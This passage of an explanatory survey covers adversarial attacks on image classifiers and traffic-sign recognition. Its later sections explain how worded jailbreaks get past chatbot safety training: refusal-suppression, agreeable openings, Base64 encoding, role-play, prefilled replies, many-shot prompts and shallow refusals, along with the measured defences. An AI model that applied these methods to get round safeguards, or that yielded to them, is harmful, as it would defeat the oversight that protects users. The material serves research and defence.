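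An attack built on a substitute model can work better than a direct attack if the target's gradients are misleading. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on digits attacked with ε = 0.15. A direct FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 fooled it on 10.12% of digits, but images built on a substitute fooled it on 38.54%. The training had hidden the directions in which the network was vulnerable without removing the vulnerability. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.31%.

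### Attacking through queries alone

An attacker can also skip the substitute and work directly from the target's replies. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss L from them and estimate how it changes along any pattern of pixel changes u:

slope along u ≈ [L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and each estimate takes two queries. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Changing all the pixels at once in random patterns and combining the results gives a rough direction with far fewer queries. With 50 patterns per step and 100 steps, the attack uses 10,000 queries for one image.

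If the service returns only a label, most small changes to the image reveal nothing because the label stays the same. The attacker can instead start from a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original, stopping just before the label changes back. By halving the remaining interval with each query, the attacker can locate this boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point and uses the resulting labels to work out the boundary's orientation, which shows where to look for a boundary point closer to the original. Fifty rounds, each with 200 random changes and ten queries to find the boundary again, would take 10,500 queries. A label carries less information than a probability, so the attacker generally needs more queries to get an equally small change.

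An attack that queries the target directly needs new queries for every image, while a substitute has to be trained only once. In the Amazon and Google experiments, the researchers needed only 2,000 queries to train a substitute, which they then used to attack 10,000 digits. Querying the target directly, however, does not depend on two models making the same mistakes.

### Patterns that people do not see

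In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that separately trained networks share weaknesses because they learn the same faint patterns from the data. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. An attack that reverses such a pattern can fool other networks that rely on it.

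Their definitions cover a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes each image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.
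- It is useful but non-robust if it passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose a faint stripe is one brightness step lighter than its surroundings in every photograph of a dog and one step darker in every photograph of a cat. The stripe predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can darken pixels by two steps can give any dog photograph the stripe found in cat photographs.

### The relabelling experiment

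To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that all appeared to have the wrong label. They first trained a standard network, a ResNet-50, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then chose a new label for each training image and used PGD to alter the image until the network tended to give that label. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

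One version assigned the new labels at random. The other moved every class along by one, so that all the cats became "deer" and all the dogs "frog". The second version is a harder test, because a network that learned to recognise visible cats from these images would call a normal cat a deer and score close to zero.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from nine groups of ImageNet classes |
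| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved along by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on shifted labels gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. It gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible animals. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) to make the alterations, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. They expected this because adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features.

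They also trained five network designs on the shifted-label images and found that the designs with higher accuracy on ordinary images were fooled more often by attacks built on the original ResNet-50. This fits the idea that the designs pick up similar faint patterns to different degrees, though five is a small sample.

### Replies and counterexamples

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. He took ten robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear model on those features alone. On the random-label images, this model reached 23.5% accuracy, which weakens the random-label result because visible features could account for a good part of it. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the original study gives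 63.3% for CIFAR-10. On the shifted-label images, the model reached only 6.81%, below chance, which supports the shifted-label result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argues that the first network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. If it associates green backgrounds with frogs, for example, it will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this account but say that it supports their own. They reason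 that the second network could do well on normal images only if the associations it copied were useful there.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same task and searched for a small change that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

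The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong label t, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct label y. Nakkiran then tested the images on newly trained networks of the same design, counting only the chosen wrong label as a success. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment. These are his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
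| Success on the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the images: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network trained on the images: shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

So an attack can succeed without using patterns that other networks share. These images may still contain useful faint patterns, though. The second term of the formula may strengthen the faint patterns of the correct class, which the training set then presents under the wrong label. That alone could teach a new network the wrong association. The table also shows that the strength of the original result depends on the attack. With ordinary PGD in this setting, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, whereas in the original experiment it gave the correct one more often.

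Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task that he argues has no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Pixel values ranged from −1 to +1, and a linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, could be fooled on almost every test image by a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

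Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing flaws such as memorisation will not remove the problem. The evidence supports this claim, and Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the attack that avoided shared patterns also failed on new networks.

### When transfer succeeds or fails

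Attacks can transfer poorly between models even when they are trained on the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on labelled images with networks trained in three ways that need no labels: matching two altered views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. Attacks transferred well between three different designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks had the same design.

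Li and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to contain mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. They trained networks on these images by all four methods and measured the accuracy of each as a fraction of what the same method achieved on normal images. In the worst case the fraction was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images rebuilt from robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and carry little information about what is in the picture. This limits how widely the explanation applies, but it doesn't refute the relabelling experiment, which was about classifiers trained on labels.

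Classifiers trained on labels can share weaknesses even when they work very differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used FGSM and PGD to make adversarial images against a neural network, then tested them on older types of classifier, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. These classifiers received a hand-designed summary of the image's edge directions instead of its pixels, but the researchers found that this gave no protection. Even very crude attacks can transfer. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes altering images with a filter that recalculates each pixel from its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. At the stronger of two settings, a filter tuned for one network, VGG, did slightly better against another, ResNet, than the filter tuned for ResNet. That setting changes pixels by a root-mean-square of about 25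 brightness steps, so the alteration is clearly visible.

Adversarial training may make networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transferred more strongly among adversarially trained classifiers than among ordinary ones or between the two groups. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, an attack designed to transfer. An attacker who has one adversarially trained network may therefore have a good substitute for another, even if the two have different designs.

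Whether an attack transfers also depends on the stage at which the attacker makes the change. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were built on, or slightly less well. Changes to the numbers inside the network, after one or more layers of processing, were as effective as pixel changes on the networks they were built on but mostly failed on new ones.

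Two networks can always give the same output but represent images differently inside. Suppose the first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of internal values for image x and w is a list of weights. The second rotates the internal values and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both. But if an attacker finds the best change to the first network's internal values and adds it to the second's, the effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and a rotated copy of w. For a random rotation, this cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the change pushes the output the wrong way. The cosine's average size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal values, so with 512 values only about 3.5% of the effect remains on average.

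The argument explains why attacks on pixels can transfer, but it relies on the two networks responding identically to every image. Real networks can give the same answers for nearly all ordinary photographs but respond differently to altered ones, which is why Nakkiran's attack could fail on almost every new network even though it changed only pixels.

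## Attacks on physical objects seen by cameras

An attacker who puts a pattern on an object does not control the pixels that reach the model. A camera on a moving car sees a road sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, and the background and lighting vary too. Printers get some colours wrong, and a camera may not register a change of one or two brightness steps.

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool an image classifier when photographed with a phone held nearly straight on. Images made by the standard gradient methods often failed when photographed from other angles.

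### Averaging over random transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this problem by simulating the disturbances during the search. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The variable t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light and some camera noise, and t(x′) is what the classifier receives. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability it gives to the target label y\*. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible changes. It measures them in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. At each step, the program draws a new batch of transformations and follows the gradient averaged over that batch.

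Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.70 from both. An attack optimized only for the front view would select the first pattern. An attack that maximizes the average log probability over both views would select the second, which averages −0.36 compared with −2.3 for the first.

For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

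Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they had. In simulation, the classifier gave 200 altered objects their target labels in 83.4% of views on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the randomly chosen target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
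| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Making an attack work across a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance.

### A patch that works in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. They designed a sticker that an attacker can place next to any object, by choosing the patch p that maximises

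average over x, t and l of log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t))

A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p transformed by t and pasted at location l. Because the average also covers many different images, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. The researchers suggest that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to an image even when it contains several objects. In their explanation, the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

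"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) describes a demonstration in which the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches of several sizes into test images, using 400 images for each size, and the patches produced the label "toaster" far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. Patches trained using four networks could fool a fifth, but the printed patch fooled an independent phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

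### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real road signs. They looked for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J is the loss for the target label. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match it. The pictures included real photographs taken at different distances and angles, because simulated transformations alone might miss some physical effects. To place the stickers, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, then put the mask where the changes had clustered.

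The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one on American signs (91% clean accuracy) and one on German signs with American stop signs added (95.7%). They photographed the altered stop signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed signs with a phone on a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful if the classifier labeled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit, which was 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second.

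| Alteration | Classifier | Success, still photographs | Success, video frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed poster of the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded by a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers also had access to the classifiers' weights and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one.

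A car's camera images aren't cropped around each object, so the car needs a detector, a model that both finds and names the objects in a whole scene. The title of a reply from the same year states its argument: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method could fool the YOLO detector.

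### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the US and tried to prevent them from detecting signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs.

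The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including a version of the stop-sign stickers designed for detectors. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers built each attack using two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times by driving past the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

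The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the original papers generally averaged success over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. One of the attacks reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this study.

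UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced the study as a demonstration of the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks. That description fits the two successes much better than the 28 failures. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems generous, since it counts every car sold by five brands, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

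### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a design they call spatial memorisation, in which a car remembers a sign after detecting it once. They put a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work during the whole approach, while a fake sign only has to be detected once.

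Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

hiding: x^m  appearing: 1 − (1 − x)^m

When x = 0.5 and m = 5, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3% of the time, and an attack that fakes one succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

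The researchers applied a more general version of these formulas to outdoor measurements on public detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the correction lowered the stop-sign stickers' success rate from a frame average of 56.8% to 6.6%. For another group's published attacks, tested on detectors other than the one used to build them, the corrected success rates were 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack.

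Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not memorise signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did memorise them. Most of the patches may not have transferred to the cars' models. The formulas may also underestimate how well hiding attacks work, because the stretches are unlikely to be independent. If a patch fools a model throughout the approach or not at all, multiplying the probabilities makes it look weaker than it is.

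A later study supports the prediction that fake signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or logos but that detectors classify as road signs. They tested the pictures on cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon, driving past ten times for each combination of sign and position and clearing the system's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of all runs.

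In Ma and colleagues' outdoor tests on a public detector, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun but 47.8% at night, while the fake speed limit still worked in 96.6% at night. They argue that memorisation would let even the weaker night-time attack succeed on a car, but they did not test a fake stop sign on either vehicle. The pictures were also not especially inconspicuous, because although only 21% of 121 participants took them for real signs, just 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

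### From a misread sign to a dangerous manoeuvre

In both sets of commercial tests, success meant that the car displayed the wrong thing or failed to display a sign. Neither set measured whether a production car braked, steered or sped up as a result. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three rival attacks never made it stop. The researchers attributed this mainly to range, because a car that detects a fake sign only from close by has too little time to react.

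Other parts of a driving system can compensate for a model's mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could still have no effect on the full system, which also tracks objects over time and plans a path. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens by placing patches in the CARLA simulator and running three complete driving programs past them.

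Patches meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program, but patches meant to steer it off course needed more tailoring to each program. Two of the programs plan a series of points for the car to follow. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the program discard them and steer towards the target. The controller that turns the planned points into steering and throttle commands can also weaken an attack. All three programs came from a research competition, and Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed car that used them.

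These safeguards do not make whole systems safe. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that turn camera images directly into a driving path. On a driving benchmark, its patch raised the rate at which one planner came within a dangerously short time of a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives in front of its victim and displays a series of patches to lead it to a destination the attacker chose. The paper demonstrates this in the CARLA simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small model car. Neither result shows how a production car, which may combine its cameras with maps or other sensors, would behave at full speed in traffic.

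Researchers carried out all these attacks, and they could choose the site and the weather and try again after a failure. The results therefore can't show how often criminals would attempt such attacks or how well the attacks would work. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also cover the sign or take it down, which requires no knowledge of the car's software and works on human drivers too.

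## Worded jailbreaks and why safety training misses them

Most early attacks on chatbots required no knowledge of the software. People asked ChatGPT to play a character who ignores all rules, or hid a forbidden request among innocent ones, and often got an answer. Developers trained their models to refuse the popular jailbreaks, and users found new ones. In "Jailbroken", Wei and colleagues tried to explain why this kept happening by proposing two ways in which safety training fails. They used these ideas to design new attacks, which they tested on the leading models of spring 2023.

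### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train chatbots to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for attacks that set the first two aims against the third. Their running example is a mild request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused this request when asked directly. The attacker adds an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the training text, people who have just agreed to something rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

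A second attack of this kind bans the words that refusals usually contain. Following the ban makes the model less likely to start with an apology. Once it has started to answer, it is unlikely to break off, again because text that does so is unusual.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, GPT-4 had seen enough Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, to read requests written in it. Its safety training probably contained no such requests, so it had never learned to refuse them. The same problem can occur with ciphers, rare languages or unusual output formats.

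A developer can close a gap by adding examples of it to the safety training, but there are always others. Competing objectives are harder to remove because they come from what the developer is training the model to do.

### Thirty methods and two sets of requests

Wei and colleagues gave the attacker black-box access through a chat interface, with no control over the system prompt or earlier messages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, always taking the model's most likely next token so that chance would not affect the replies.

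The researchers used two sets of forbidden requests. The curated set had 32. Half came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and included every harmful example used to evaluate the model there. The other half came from Anthropic's own attempts to provoke its models, so both companies had already worked on requests like these. For the second set, the researchers generated 317 requests with GPT-4. They removed any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack and did not look at the set until they had collected the replies.

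Of the 30 methods, one sent the request unaltered, and several were weakened versions of other methods, included to find out which parts mattered. Four were popular jailbreaks from a website where users shared them. The strongest methods combined several simple techniques in one prompt.

The researchers read and labelled every reply themselves, because many were in code or garbled. A refusal counted as a failed attack, and a harmful, on-topic reply as a success. They labelled anything else "unclear", such as a bath bomb recipe in answer to a question about bombs. The table gives the attack success rate per request.

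| Method | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% | – | – |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Four techniques combined | 69% | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one method succeeds | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The last row describes an attacker who tries every available method and needs only one to succeed. On the curated set this attacker had 28 methods, and on the larger set only the three named in the table. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that the researchers had not tuned their attacks to the 32 curated requests.

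Claude's zeros in the second row probably result from targeted training, since there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training worked on every role-play attack in the study, but not on the combined techniques. Claude also refused a harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn", when it was placed inside the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to recognise the style of the attack instead of the harm in the request.

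### Do the two explanations hold up?

Wei and colleagues tested the first explanation by changing the part of each attack that should matter if the explanation is right. Telling GPT-4 to open with an enthusiastic agreement succeeded on 22% of the curated requests, while telling it to open with "Hello!" succeeded on 6%. Rules against the language of refusal succeeded on 25%, while reversed rules that encouraged apologies and disclaimers succeeded on none.

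With 32 requests, the first comparison is 7 successes against 2, which could be chance. The second is 8 against 0, which is much less likely to be. On Claude, neither version of the opening-phrase attack worked, and banning refusals succeeded on 16% of requests.

Base64 attacks on GPT-4 succeeded on 34% of requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, on 9% when only the request was, and on 6% when only the reply was. If the attack worked only because the input was unfamiliar, encoding the reply should have made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether the model refuses also depends partly on what it has already written. The cheerful opening exploits the same weakness, so one attack can draw on both failures.

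These experiments show that the two ideas are useful for designing attacks. The experiments are weaker evidence about why the attacks work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the models or their training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and they call for similar work on open models.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

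In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked for where in a reply a model with safety training differs from the same model without it. They used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models whose developers had released both versions.

The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of these openings alone, the researchers supplied the first few words of replies from versions of Llama and Gemma without safety training. This Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 requests when it wrote the whole reply, but to only 2.1% when the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore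 achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing only the opening.

Qi and colleagues found signs of this. They fed harmful answers to both versions of each model and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

The consequence follows from how a language model builds a reply. If x is the request and h is a harmful answer with first token h₁, then

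P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose both factors start at 0.5, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.25. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability falls to 0.0005 and the model looks safe. But if an attacker can get the first token written some other way, the probability of the harmful answer is just the second factor, which is still 0.5.

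Ordinary training provides little signal to change that second factor. People who write example replies for training don't write ones that start to explain a crime and then stop halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, so once the model always opens with a refusal, it never produces the later part of a harmful answer and is never penalized for it.

Some services, and all openly released models, let the user write the start of the model's reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. With 40 tokens, it did so for 57.0%. This works like the cheerful-opening attack, except that the attacker writes the opening directly instead of prompting the model to write it.

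They then trained the model further on 256 deliberately odd examples, in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and switches abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The attack success rates per request fell for every attack they tried:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
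| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automatic search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful for ordinary tasks, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its resistance improved most against the attack that most resembled the new examples, while automatic search still succeeded half as often as before.

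Shallow training also helps explain why refusals are easy to train away. Six training steps on 100 harmful questions and answers raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens during such training, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

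Even well into a harmful reply, a model apparently has the information that the text is harmful but does not use it when choosing the next word. The later paper *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a harmful reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could then detect the harm from the model's internal values, and did so more reliably the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens.

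The depth of refusals also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, staged training raised the average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. So shallow refusals result from common training methods, and developers can address them.

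### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A model can also learn from its prompt. If a user shows it several English sentences with French translations, it will translate the next one, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) uses it to get around safety training. The prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. The real request comes last, and the model continues the pattern by complying with it too.

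The attack became possible when developers increased the amount of text a model can read at once from about the length of a long essay to that of several novels. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. In one comparison, about 128 examples were enough to make every model, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

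Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−average log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets how unlikely that reply is at the start, α sets how fast extra examples make it more likely, and K is the floor for the left side. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship in a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

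The formula can be used to judge defences. Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5, and an attack needs 128 examples. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 512 examples. If it halves α instead, the attacker needs 128², or 16,384. Only the second change makes the attack impractical, and Anil and colleagues could not produce it. Ordinary safety training raised C and left α about the same. Training on the attack itself had the same effect. For that, they taught models to respond well to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30.

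A likely reason is that the attack uses the model's ability to pick up patterns from examples, which developers want to keep because it makes the model more useful. Harmless tasks followed power laws of the same form, and *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the study, describes the attack as a special case of this ability, known as in-context learning.

The attack also works across topics if the examples are varied. For requests about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every topic except deception worked as well as examples about deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already know any part of the answer.

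A simple defence, placing a written warning before and after the prompt, worked much better than retraining. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception requests from 61% to 2%, while showing the model examples of refusals beforehand cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use, or whether an attacker who knew about it could get around it.

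Many-shot jailbreaking fits both explanations in "Jailbroken". Continuing a pattern competes with refusing, and very long prompts probably lay outside the safety training of the time. The power law also gives a measure of how much a given amount of training helps, which neither explanation predicts.

### Can anyone prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tried to show mathematically that safety training always leaves some jailbreak possible. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a recipe for a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. This limit plays the same role as the perturbation budget in attacks on images.

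The proof depends on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not eliminate them.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can move the model's probabilities a distance ε towards harmful answers.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some small threshold p. With p = 0.01, that means about one harmful answer in every hundred tries. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

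1 − γ·(1 − Φ(a + √(n−1)·ε))

Here n is the number of possible answers, a increases with the number of harmful ones, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The quantity γ measures how tightly training has concentrated the model's behaviour in the safe region, compared with behaviour spread evenly over all possibilities.

Suppose n is 10,001, a is 0 and ε is 0.03. The term in brackets after Φ is then 3, and 1 − Φ(3) is 0.00135. If γ is 10, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least 98.7%. If γ is 1,000, the formula's lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

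The theorem therefore leaves open the practical question of whether real safety training can make γ large enough, or ε small enough, to escape its conclusion. Su and colleagues argue that training can't, because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than a developer can balance with safe examples. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns typical training data and is not part of the proof. Their framework also does not fully cover conversations with several turns.

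Their experiment bears more directly on competing objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier version. The penalty keeps the model fluent and useful, but also pulls it back towards its old answers to harmful requests. Wei and colleagues had pointed to this penalty as one reason safety and pretraining conflict. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests only, so that it pulled the model towards the answers its earlier version gave when the request came with a reminder about ethical standards.

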